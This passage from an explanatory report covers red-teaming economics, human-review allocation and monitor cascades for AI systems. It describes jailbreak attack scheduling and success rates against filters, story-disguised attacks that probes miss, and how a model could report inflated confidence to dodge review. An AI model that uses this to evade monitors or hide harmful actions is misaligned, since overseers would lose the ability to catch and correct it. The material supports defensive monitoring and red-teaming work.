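*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) tests four ways of choosing which attacks to try first. Each method could make up to five attempts on each harmful request, drawing on 30 published attacks and stopping at the first success. The simplest method tried attacks in order of their past success on 50 other requests. The second had a language model rank the attacks for each request, using those past results and descriptions of the attacks. The third used *Thompson sampling*, a standard bandit method that keeps a range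 of plausible success rates for each attack. It picks a random number from each range and starts with the attack whose number is highest. Attacks with little evidence have wide ranges, so they sometimes get tried. The fourth combined the language model's ranking with feedback from earlier requests.

The table shows results for GPT-5.2, alone and with LlamaGuard, a filter that detects harmful content. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models process. The figures for tokens per success include the tokens used to choose the attacks.

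| Method | Success, no filter | Tokens per success | Success, with filter | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past success rates | 77.0% | 4,600 | 19.0% | 70,100 |
| Language model's ranking | 79.0% | 19,300 | 28.0% | 114,500 |
| Thompson sampling | 77.6% | 3,100 | 25.4% | 45,500 |
| Ranking plus feedback | 79.8% | 18,000 | 34.6% | 65,200 |

Without the filter, the more elaborate methods barely improved on past success rates. Adding the filter made the old ranking a poor guide. The attack with the best record fell out of the top ten, and learning from feedback became much more valuable.

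The language model used about 12,000 tokens per request to rank the attacks, while the attacks themselves used about 2,400 under the combined method without the filter. About 90% of the ranking model's input was cached text, which providers usually charge less for, so the difference in cost is smaller than the difference in tokens. Thompson sampling used no tokens for scheduling and had the lowest cost per success in both settings, at least before any discount for cached text.

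Keeping records mattered more than any of these refinements. The simplest method succeeded on 77% of requests to the unfiltered model when it had past results, but on 19% without them, because it then amounted to a random order. Thompson sampling, which learns as it goes, reached 64% without past results.

In *RedTWIZ*, Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025) describe a similar choice they faced in the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, where teams attacked and defended coding assistants. Their system probed each defending model, then concentrated on the strategies and goals that had scored best against it. Separate tests showed that no single ranking of strategies would suit every model. One strategy succeeded 77.5% of the time against Amazon's Nova Pro and a related one 44.5%, but against Claude 3.5 Sonnet the first succeeded 31.5% of the time and the second 53%.

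Such a system also depends on judging its own successes correctly. To detect malicious code, Horal and colleagues rejected an automated judge that missed almost no real successes. More than a third of the successes it reported were false, and these would have drawn effort towards attacks that didn't work. The judge they chose instead missed a quarter of real successes.

Both projects show how to get more successes from attacks a team already has. Neither measures how fast it would find new types of failure, and a scheduler with a fixed library of 30 attacks can't discover new ones. These methods are most useful to developers for cheaply rechecking a model after each change, which leaves experts more time to work on new kinds of attack.

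### The price of one more finding

Expert hours per jailbreak are a rough measure of the effort needed for each finding. In December 2025, the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reported that the institute's experts needed about 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), by Davies, who works at the institute, reported that the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months for some models. The time also varied with the type of harm, from about 5 hours for biological misuse to 10 minutes for other harmful content.

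At an assumed $200 an hour, the cost of finding a jailbreak rose from about $33 to $1,400. That is a large increase for an attacker with little money or skill, but $1,400 is still very cheap for a developer if the finding lets it prevent serious misuse. Seven hours per finding is therefore no reason to stop red-teaming. By then the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and CybersecAsia reports that the institute found one in GPT-5.5 within hours in 2026.

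These figures compare the time to the first finding on one model with the time to the first finding on another. They show that safeguards improved, but they don't measure how quickly returns fall when a team keeps working on the same model. A second universal jailbreak might take another seven hours, much longer, or only a few minutes if it is a variation on the first.

The Fable 5 bounty suggests that universal jailbreaks take much longer to find. Participants found none in 1,000 hours. If each hour counts as an independent trial, this implies, with 95% confidence, that finding one takes at least 330 hours on average. But bounty participants differ in skill and often try similar ideas, so their hours are less productive than those of the institute's specialists.

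Timm and colleagues estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by combining known techniques at random and testing 1,000 combinations on each model. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one area, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Their estimate assumes a tester who saves money by first trying each combination on eight requests per area, then running the full test of about a hundred only if at least half succeed. On that basis, finding one universal jailbreak cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, where *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding one would cost at least $14,000.

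Those prices assume that the attacker already has the team's tools, and they apply only to this search method. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. They also found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, the model the AI Security Institute had broken within hours. OpenAI may have strengthened its safeguards between the two tests, but the difference in methods could also explain the results. A developer that relied on the cheaper search might conclude that there was nothing left to find when it had exhausted only that method.

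### Counting findings

A red team that earns credit for each finding has a reason to look where findings are easy to get. Once it has one working jailbreak, it can produce variations in minutes, while a search for an unfamiliar weakness may take weeks and yield nothing.

Counting jailbreaks can overstate how many different weak points red-teaming has found. In the leaderboard tests, random search found 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 in 1,000 attempts, and expert-guided combinations produced 385 in 500. But the experts mostly succeeded in the same areas as the random search, and Timm and colleagues concluded that the experts had improved attacks on known weak points instead of finding different ones. Their cost estimates therefore discount near-duplicates, so ten versions of one technique count for much less than ten separate techniques.

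Wei and colleagues required their search to cover six categories of failure and to vary its prompts. Without the coverage requirement, it found 44 vulnerabilities instead of 47, but they came from only two categories. Without the variety requirement, it still found 39, but the number of new attack patterns fell from 12 to 6. Tracking only the total would therefore miss most of the loss in breadth.

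They also had experts score each finding from 1 to 10 on severity, breadth, novelty and reproducibility. Severity makes up 40% of the combined score and the others 20% each. This gives a team less reason to collect trivial failures, but it can also rank a moderately severe finding above one of maximum severity. Wei and colleagues class a finding as high-severity if its combined score is at least 7. A finding that scored 5 for severity and 10 for everything else would qualify with an 8, while one that scored 10 for severity and 4 for everything else would get 6.4 and not qualify.

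Expected harm is severity multiplied by likelihood, so a high score for novelty shouldn't make up for low severity. Novelty matters mainly because a new type of failure probably needs a repair the developer hasn't made. The developer could credit the red team directly for the fall in expected harm after each repair. A second report of the same weakness would then earn no credit unless it showed that the repair had failed. A team that spent a month finding one serious flaw could earn more credit than a team that reported fifty minor ones.

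## Experiments on where to spend human review

A widely used model produces far more output than people can read, so a developer has to choose which cases its reviewers see. Machine-learning researchers study a closely related problem called *active learning*, which is choosing the cases people label instead of drawing them at random. The simplest method sends people the cases the model is least sure about.

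Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, simulated a classifier that sorts cases into two classes and gives each case a probability. They assumed that the probabilities were accurate and that reviewers never made mistakes. Under these ideal conditions, an unreviewed case with a probability of 0.5 has a 50% chance of being misclassified, and one with a probability of 0.9 has a 10% chance. If all errors matter equally, the best method is therefore to review the cases closest to 0.5 first and work outwards.

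The simulations showed diminishing returns, with regions where more review added very little. How early that happens depends on how the probabilities are spread. In the balanced version of the simulation, most of them lie near 0 or 1, and the distribution implies these figures:

| Share of cases reviewed | Accuracy | Chance that the next review corrects an error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88.2% | 50% |
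| 10% | 91.0% | 22% |
| 25% | 93.8% | 16% |
| 50% | 97.0% | 10% |
| 100% | 100% | – |

The first 10% of reviews correct an average of 0.28 errors each, and the last 50% correct about 0.06 each. Accuracy would level off sooner if the classifier separated easy cases from hard ones more sharply. If it were always right on 90% of cases and no better than chance on the other 10%, reviewing that 10% would correct every error.

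Real models and reviewers break these assumptions. A model can be confident and wrong, so its worst errors go to the back of the review queue. It can also be unsure about a question on which people disagree, so one more label does little to settle it. Some uncertain cases are trivial, are expensive to check, or call for the same action whatever the answer.

### Neyman's rule

Importance and cost are easiest to include when the aim is to estimate averages, such as how often a model misbehaves on each of several kinds of task. If human labels for a task have variance A, the average of n labels has an expected squared error of A/n. Let w be the importance of accuracy on that task and c the cost of a label. One more label then reduces the weighted error by about wA/n², or wA/(cn²) per unit of cost. Making that figure equal across tasks, as the equal-marginal-return rule requires, gives

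n ∝ √(wA/c)

This is *Neyman's rule*, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who published the original version in 1934. Because of the square root, a task gets only twice as many labels if its accuracy matters four times as much, and half as many if its labels cost four times as much.

*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) applied the rule to 68 survey questions whose variances ranged from 0.024 to 0.239. If the questions are equally important and cost the same to label, the hardest should get √(0.239/0.024), or about 3.2 times as many labels as the easiest. Under the rule, 100 labels for those two questions would be split 76 to the hardest and 24 to the easiest. Their combined squared error would be 21% lower than with 50 each, so about 79 labels split this way would match the error of 100 split equally.

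### Correcting AI predictions with human labels

The variances in that example measure the variation in people's answers that AI predictions don't explain. Suppose an AI classifier flags 6% of 100,000 conversations as harmful. People label a random 500 of them and find harm in 4%, while the classifier flagged 7% of the same 500. The classifier overestimated by 3 percentage points in the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 100,000 is 6 − 3 = 3%.

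The uncertainty in this estimate comes mainly from how much the gap between human and AI answers varies from case to case. Good predictions make the gap steadier and reduce the number of labels needed. Poor ones add noise, so the method multiplies every prediction by a coefficient λ between 0 and 1:

estimate = λ × (average prediction for all cases) + average of (human label − λ × prediction) in the sample

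With λ = 1 the estimate is 3%, and with λ = 0 it is the plain human average of 4%. The method picks the λ that minimizes the variance of the part that predictions don't explain. This *residual variance* is the A in Neyman's rule.

For the survey, GPT-4.1-mini predicted each respondent's answers from that person's profile. The best λ was zero for 26 of the 68 questions. On 21 of these, the model gave the same answer for everyone, and on the other five, its predictions tended to run opposite to the respondents' answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, respondents' average agreement with their own earlier answers was 0.817, compared with 0.757 for their agreement with the AI predictions, so part of the residual variance is noise that a better model could not remove.

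A developer doesn't know the residual variances before collecting labels. Ye and colleagues estimate them while spending the budget:

1. Collect three human labels for every question and pair each with an AI prediction.
2. Estimate λ and the residual variance for each question, then add an allowance for uncertainty, which is larger for questions with few labels.
3. Give the next label to the question where it promises the largest reduction in weighted error per unit of cost.
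4. Update that question's estimates and repeat step 3 until the budget runs out.

The allowance protects hard questions that look easy by chance. If 20% of people would answer yes to a question, there is a 51% chance that the first three people asked all answer no. The estimated variance is then zero, and without the allowance the question would get no more labels.

### Why the savings were smaller on real data

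Ye and colleagues compared their method with equal allocation in a simulation with 100 questions and on the real survey, where each question had 651 to 2,058 respondents. Both comparisons used AI-corrected estimates. The ideal allocation in the table is the one a developer would choose if it knew every residual variance in advance.

| | Simulation | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Expected error above the ideal, equal allocation | 36.4% | about 10% |
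| Expected error above the ideal, adaptive method | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| Labels that the ideal allocation would save | about 27% | about 9% |
| Most labels the adaptive method saved | 22.7% | 4.5% |

The errors are for a budget of 2,000 labels. The third row follows from the first because error falls in proportion to the number of labels.

Most of the difference arises because the survey left little room to improve on equal allocation, which wastes many labels only when questions differ greatly in difficulty. The survey's hardest question had ten times the residual variance of its easiest, but most questions fell in between. If half had been as hard as the hardest and half as easy as the easiest, equal allocation would have been about 27% worse than the ideal. Ye and colleagues chose a wide spread of difficulty and AI quality for the simulation. When they narrowed the spread of difficulty, the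 advantage over equal allocation shrank to 2.7% of the error.

On the survey, equal allocation gave more accurate results than learned allocation when there were fewer than about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question. Learned allocation did worse mainly because of 25 yes-or-no questions. When early answers to a question happened to be lopsided, the estimated variance fell, and the method shifted labels to other questions while its estimate was still wrong. A developer with a small labelling budget may therefore do better to divide it equally.

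Differences in importance and cost can make the rule much more valuable. In scenarios that Ye and colleagues constructed from the survey data, the adaptive method's error was up to 18% lower than that of equal allocation when importance, cost or difficulty varied, and up to 40% lower when they varied together. The importance of accuracy probably varies far more between kinds of AI harm than between survey questions. If accuracy is worth 10,000 times as much on one task as on another, the rule gives that task 100 times as many labels, other things being equal. The allocation then depends mostly on a judgement about importance, which labelling cannot provide.

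### Reviews that change a decision

Neyman's rule improves estimates of averages, but reviewing a single case helps only if the reviewer's answer changes what happens next. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) uses this to score cases for review. For each case, the method predicts what the reviewer might say, how each answer would change the estimated probability, and whether that would change the best action. The score is the expected gain from those changes in action.

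They tested it with an AI model that reads chest X-rays and five radiologists who each looked for five conditions, giving 25 reader-task pairs. The majority view of the other four radiologists served as the correct answer. Each method could send between 5% and 50% of the images to the reader, and the model's decision stood for the rest. The table shows the extra correct decisions per 100 images when both kinds of error count equally.

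| Share reviewed | Chosen by decision value | Chosen by model uncertainty | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 8.8 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| 20% | 16.4 | 14.4 | 7.6 |
| 50% | 33.3 | 28.0 | 20.2 |

Choosing which images to review by decision value gained 14% to 19% more than choosing them by uncertainty. Each review in the first 5% added about 0.9 correct decisions, and each one between 20% and 50% still added about 0.6. Returns stayed this high partly because the model was often wrong. Even when images were chosen at random, every ten reviews corrected a net four decisions. A developer with a more accurate model would have fewer errors to find.

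The comparison changed when correctly identifying a disease was worth five times as much as correctly ruling it out. The best policy was then to treat any patient with more than a one-in-six chance of disease. An image with a 50% probability of disease is as uncertain as possible, but a reader who lowers that probability to 30% does not change the decision to treat. With 20% of images reviewed, choosing them by decision value gained 19.1 points per 100 images, compared with 14.9 for choosing by uncertainty. Choosing the images closest to the one-in-six threshold gained 18.9 without predicting the reader's answer. Most of the advantage over choosing by uncertainty therefore came from using the right threshold, which is an easy change for a developer that knows how much each kind of error matters.

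With the values reversed, the threshold rose to five in six and review gained almost nothing, even though the radiologists knew just as much as before. No method gained more than about 0.3 points per 100 images, and for 18 of the 25 pairs, no image had a score indicating that the reader's answer would change the decision. Shah and colleagues also tried choosing the images on which the reader would most improve the model's prediction, whether or not the decision would change. With equal costs and a 5% budget, this gained 2.1 correct decisions per 100 images, about half the gain from choosing by uncertainty.

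### Equal accuracy, different review needs

A model's stated confidence can predict its errors better or worse than its accuracy suggests. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about patient records, such as whether an intensive-care patient had developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave a verdict and a confidence level, and a human received the verdicts with confidence below a chosen threshold.

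Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. Showing with 95% confidence that the AI and reviewers together were at least 76% reliable required review of 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 29.6% with Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's confidence was better at separating correct verdicts from incorrect ones, ranking the correct one higher 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4 and 50% for chance. The published results imply that about 84% of the Sonnet 5 verdicts that skipped review were right, compared with about 78% for GPT-5.4.

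The difference of 9.6 percentage points is imprecise because systems often state only a few distinct confidence levels, so a small change in the threshold can send many more cases to review. Two other systems, Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3, were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was a better guide to whether its answers were right. But people had to review 61.9% of cases for Qwen and 33.9% for MiniMax, because Qwen's nearest usable threshold overshot the target. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated only five confidence levels and could meet the target only if people reviewed every case.

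A more serious limitation is that no human reviewed any of these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would resolve 90% of the cases they received. At the chosen thresholds, Sonnet 5 would still meet the target if reviewers resolved 68%, but GPT-5.4 would need them to resolve about 81%. Under the 90% assumption, even reviewing every case would make the system right only 90% of the time.

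### What reviewers miss

People who check an AI agent's work can do much worse than 90%. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code, in two its code visibly failed an automated check, and in two it made an error that the check missed. The researchers had told participants that code could pass the check and still be wrong.

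Participants failed to fix the silent error in 43 of 71 usable attempts (61%). In 79% of those failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the error.

They had not simply skipped the checking. The table follows the 71 attempts through the stages of a successful review.

| Stage reached | Attempts |
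|---|---|
| Did more than the required check | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more participants fixed the error by reading and editing the code without a targeted test. The largest loss came when people made checks that could not have revealed the problem. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would show it immediately.

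The number of cases or hours reviewed is therefore a poor measure of how much risk reviewers remove. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but they probably spent some of the extra time making the fix. Skill also seemed to matter. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

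Feedback may be a cheap way to improve review. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done, and the share of silent errors fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Participants made extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks were relevant and more participants understood the results. At those rates, reviewing half of a system's output after feedback would fix almost as many silent errors as reviewing all of it before feedback. Some of the gain may have come from practice or from suspicion that the tasks contained traps, and the study didn't test whether the gain would last.

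### Fatigue and misplaced trust

More review can also make each review worse. Dissanayake and colleagues cite *When Help Hurts* by Fan and colleagues (2026) for evidence that repeatedly checking AI-written code adds mental load and contributes to fatigue. Dissanayake's own study used six tasks, too few to show how quickly a reviewer tires, and did not vary the workload. The earlier calculation that 500 approval requests a day could be less safe than five came from a mathematical model, so it doesn't measure how quickly reviewers tire either.

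Reviewers can come to trust an AI too much even when they aren't tired. In interviews before the experiment, regular AI users said they checked less after a run of good results. The experiment hints that this can happen quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. However, the second group had only six people, and when the researchers pooled all the delays, silent errors were no easier to catch after a visible failure. The drop could therefore be much smaller in a larger study.

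If the effect is real, review gets harder as models improve. Four of the six tasks in the experiment began with faulty code, whereas a reviewer whose agent makes one silent error in 100 tasks would typically see dozens of good results between errors. A catch rate of 39% may therefore be too high an estimate for that job. It could also be too low, because some participants said the tasks felt unimportant and they would check more when the stakes were high.

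People also can't keep up with agents by watching them work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human Oversight of Agentic Systems in Practice*, found that software developers mostly reviewed an agent's work afterwards and did little real-time monitoring. The developers also set limits on the agent and planned tasks with it before it began. Such limits can apply to many later tasks, so an hour spent setting them can cover more work than an hour spent reviewing individual outputs.

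For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model read the records of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents and judge which safeguards could have reached each failure. Human review could have reached 33%, and it was never the most direct remedy. A separate judge that read evidence the agents had ignored could have reached 74%. The model also judged that in 72% of the runs, something in the record had contradicted the error before the run failed, so reviewers might do better if they see that evidence as well as the finished output. Wang and colleagues did not rerun any task with the safeguards in place.

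### Harm that is rare, severe or hidden

Survey answers and X-rays are well suited to experiments because the outcomes are common and someone can supply a correct answer. But a harm that occurs once in 10,000 cases has a variance of only about 0.0001. Under Neyman's rule, it would get about one forty-ninth as many labels as the hardest survey question if accuracy on both were equally valuable. For the harm to get as many labels, accuracy on it would have to be about 2,400 times as valuable.

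An adaptive method would also have difficulty detecting that such a task needs attention. After 1,000 labels, there is still a 90% chance that reviewers have seen no harm, in which case the estimated variance is zero. The method would then keep assigning labels to the task only because of the allowance for uncertainty and the developer's view of the task's importance.

Severe harm creates a different problem for scores based on decision value. The X-ray study treated one type of error as five times as bad as the other. If missing a harmful output were 10,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, a developer would block any output with more than about a 0.01% chance of being harmful. The model's estimates would have to be accurate at that level, and the developer would need a very large number of cases to check them. The study also treated the majority view of other radiologists as the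 truth, so if most experts miss the same kind of harm, a developer using this method would count their mistake as correct.

None of these experiments involved an AI system that was trying to avoid review. In the clinical experiments, each system's stated confidence determined which of its verdicts people would see. A system trying to hide a harmful action could report 100% confidence. Live products that select cases automatically have the same weakness if the system under review can influence the selection.

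Random selection removes that influence, but it catches little on its own. Suppose a model takes 20 harmful actions, people review a random 5% of everything it does, and they recognise 39% of the harm they see, as in the coding experiment. They have about a 33% chance of catching at least one harmful action. Doubling either the share reviewed or the share of harm they recognise raises that chance to 55%. If the model hides its harm so well that reviewers recognise only 1% of it, even reviewing everything gives them an 18% chance.

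## Screening and escalation in deployed systems

People can't read even 5% of what a widely used model produces, so developers use a cheap monitor to screen every output and send a small share to a more expensive check. A series of checks in which each one escalates some cases to the next is called a *cascade*, and the last stage is often a human reviewer.

If the cheap monitor costs c₁ per case, the expensive check costs c₂ and the monitor escalates a share e of cases, the average cost per case is

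C = c₁ + e × c₂

A classifier might cost 0.01 cents per case and a large language model 1 cent. Running the classifier on every case and escalating 5% to the large model then costs 0.01 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.06 cents per case, about a seventeenth of the price of running the large model on everything. If the second stage is a person whose time costs $2 per case reviewed, escalating 5% costs an average of 10 cents across all cases, and the price of the classifier hardly matters. People can therefore check only a tiny share of cases, which is why many cascades use one or more models to screen cases before human review.

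Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* describes a three-stage monitor for coding agents. Fixed rules approve or deny 55% of actions. A cheap language model reviews the rest and escalates about 6% of all actions to a more powerful model, which makes the final decision. If the powerful model costs 20 times as much per action as the cheap one, the cascade costs about a twelfth as much as using the powerful model for every action. The percentages come from Apollo's internal traffic, so another company's could differ. The rules also approve read-only actions by default, which saves money but means neither model reviews them.

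### False alarms when harm is rare

A monitor with low error rates can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 case in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of harmful cases and 1% of harmless ones. In a million cases, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones, or about 111 false alarms for every true one.

At five minutes per alarm, reviewers would need about 840 hours to clear the queue, or more than nine hours for each harmful case they confirm. This estimate assumes they stay alert through a hundred false alarms in a row.

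Catching the last ten harmful cases would barely change this ratio, because even a perfect catch rate would leave 100 false alarms per true one. To bring the ratio down to one, the monitor would have to flag only about 0.009% of harmless cases. When harm is this rare, reducing false alarms saves reviewers far more time than raising the catch rate.

### Probes that read a model's internal state

An *activation probe* is a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. The model computes these numbers anyway, so the only extra computation is running the probe. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise "high-stakes" conversations, in which the model's output could have serious consequences (*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, 2025). The probes needed about a millionth of the computing power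 of language models doing the same job.

The probes were also less accurate than the best language models. When each monitor was set to flag 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither probes nor most of the language models could work alone where false alarms directly affect users. They suggested using a probe as a first filter. It would wrongly flag 20% to 40% of low-stakes cases in order to catch many more of the high-stakes ones.

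The share of traffic that the probe sends to the language model limits how much the cascade can save. If the probe costs a millionth as much to run as the language model but sends it 20% of traffic, the cascade still costs about a fifth as much as running the language model on everything.

Half the conversations in the tests were high-stakes, and McKenzie and colleagues had removed the ambiguous ones. Real traffic would be harder to classify and would produce many more false alarms per true one. They also found that as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would operate made it significantly more accurate, so the first few hours of human labelling may improve it much more than later hours.

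*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. The table compares three language models with three probes. The disguised attacks are requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as part of a story. The last column is calculated from the first two, assuming that requests are short and 1 in 10,000 is an attack.

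| Monitor | Ordinary requests flagged | Plain attacks missed | Attacks in very long prompts missed | Disguised attacks missed | False alarms per attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 33.9% | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 41.8% | 79 |
| Simple linear probe | 1.05% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 122 |
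| Probe chosen for further tests | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 77 |
| Probe found by automated search | 0.1% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 27.6% | 11 |

The simple probe was trained on short prompts and averaged its score over the whole text, so a short attack in hundreds of thousands of words of code barely changed the average. The chosen probe scores short stretches of text and keeps the highest score. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

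Kramár and colleagues also compared the gains from retraining a design with the gains from changing it. They trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best in validation. This typically cut the overall error by 0.3 percentage points, while moving from the simple design to the best one cut it by 3.9. A team with limited time would therefore do better to try another design than to keep retraining the one it has.

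Kramár and colleagues calculate an overall error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. On this measure Flash scored 2.0%, Pro 2.2% and the chosen probe 2.6%. They write that one of their probes outperforms all the language models, but in their detailed results Flash and Pro both have lower error than every probe. The probes' advantage is that they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models. The chosen probe still missed more than two-fifths of the disguised attacks, so a low overall error doesn't mean that a monitor stops determined attackers.

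The lowest error came from a cascade in which the probe decided the clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% to Flash. If those requests are of average length, the cascade costs about a twelfth as much as running Flash on every request, according to the formula. Kramár and colleagues also report a cascade that beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost, which would mean escalating only about 2% of requests. The margins of error are wide, so the improvement in accuracy is uncertain, but the saving is large.

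Escalating more than the best share of cases raised the cascade's cost and lowered its accuracy, because Flash's verdicts began to replace the probe's on cases where the probe had been confident. At every level of spending, a cascade with Flash did better than one with Pro, the stronger model.

### When another stage stops paying

In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) derives the rule for setting the thresholds in a longer cascade. The thresholds are best when the last case escalated at each stage brings the same expected gain in accuracy per unit of further cost, including the cost of any later stages the case may reach. This is again the equal-marginal-return rule.

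Bouchard then tested how many stages are worth having, using eight language models, five sets of questions and nine ways of scoring a model's confidence. Cascades of two models were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model available for the same budget. Allowing more than two models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest gain was 0.43 points. Accuracy sometimes fell, by as much as 1.6 points in one comparison on general-knowledge questions. A longer cascade has more settings, so it is easier to fit them to quirks of the tuning data.

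Escalation helps only when the first model is wrong and the next one is right. Suppose a model escalates 100 answers, 40 of them wrong. If the second model corrects 25 of these but gets 5 wrong that were right, escalation adds 20 correct answers. If the questions are hard for both models, the second might correct only 6 and still get 5 wrong that were right, so the same 100 escalations would add only one correct answer.

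Bouchard checked this explanation with simulated confidence scores. When the scores were very accurate and reflected only whether the current model was right, a third model helped on four of the five question sets. When equally accurate scores also reflected difficulty that the models shared, the gains disappeared. These experiments tested question answering in subjects such as mathematics and coding, not harm detection, but monitors will have the same problem if the same cases are hard for all of them.

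The result of combining monitors depends heavily on whether they share false alarms. *Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026) describes two-stage checking in terms of likelihood ratios. The monitor in the earlier example is 90 times as likely to flag a harmful case as a harmless one, so its flag multiplies the odds of harm by 90. A flag from a second monitor with the same ratio multiplies the odds by 90 again if the two monitors' errors are independent, but if the errors are correlated, the two stages amount to a single check.

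The table applies this to the same million cases, 100 of them harmful. Both monitors have the same error rates, and a case reaches a person only if both flag it.

| Arrangement | Harmful cases caught | False alarms | False alarms per true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 90 | 9,999 | 111 |
| Second monitor with independent errors | 81 | 100 | 1.2 |
| Second monitor repeats half the false alarms | 81 | 5,000 | 62 |
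| Second monitor always agrees with the first | 90 | 9,999 | 111 |

If the developer escalates only cases that both monitors flag, and the monitors' errors are independent, the queue shrinks from about 840 hours of work to 15, but the system misses nine more harmful cases. If the second monitor always agrees with the first, the developer pays for it and gains nothing. This is also true if the developer escalates cases that either monitor flags, because identical monitors would still miss ten of the 100 harmful cases, while independent ones would miss only one.

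Two monitors built on the same model are likely to be near the bottom of the table. They learned from the same data, so both may flag a security student's homework as an attack and miss an attack disguised as fiction. Rewording their instructions may not make them much more different. Kramár and colleagues tried eight other prompts for their language-model monitors and saw no significant improvement.

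Monitors that work in different ways are more likely to complement each other. McKenzie and colleagues found that a probe combined with a less accurate small language model outperformed the probe alone, which suggests that the two made different errors. A developer can check whether two monitors make different errors by running both on the same labelled cases and counting how many of the first monitor's false alarms and misses the second repeats.

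### What OpenAI and Anthropic monitor

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a cascade of four automated layers that runs before people respond: activation probes, then a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates it, and a further automated investigation. The company monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

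Four layers may be justified despite Bouchard's results, because his models all answered the same question from the same text. An investigating agent can look for evidence that earlier layers lacked, such as what a program did when it ran. With that evidence, it is less likely to repeat their mistakes than a larger model rereading the same transcript.

OpenAI checks its internal agent monitoring system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic and red-teaming. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) found several gaps in the system as of 21 July 2026, when changes to it were still in progress.

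Oversight of its own agents is one of three things Anthropic measures for the public, alongside AI's share of its research and its use of computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* defines this measure as the company's ability to oversee and intervene in what AI agents do on its systems. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that agents now pass dozens of tasks to other agents, which makes it harder for people to track who decided what. Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company to monitor these figures, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

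A developer can hold up each of an agent's actions until a check approves it, or review the actions afterwards. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the second method, called offline monitoring. Monitors read transcripts of what agents have done, and people examine the suspicious ones and decide how to respond. This doesn't slow the agent down, but it can only prevent harm that hasn't happened yet. An agent that takes one action a minute will take 360 more before a review six hours later.

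Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has extended offline monitoring from high-risk evaluations and training to most other internal use of its frontier agents. The company is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

Extending a monitor to uncovered activity can be worth more than making it more accurate. If a monitor catches 90% of the harm in the activity it covers but covers only 80% of activity, and harm is equally common in the rest, it catches 72% overall. Raising its catch rate to 95% brings that to 76%, while covering all activity brings it to 90%. The gain from wider coverage is larger if the uncovered activity is riskier than the rest.

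### Why counting blocks doesn't measure harm prevented

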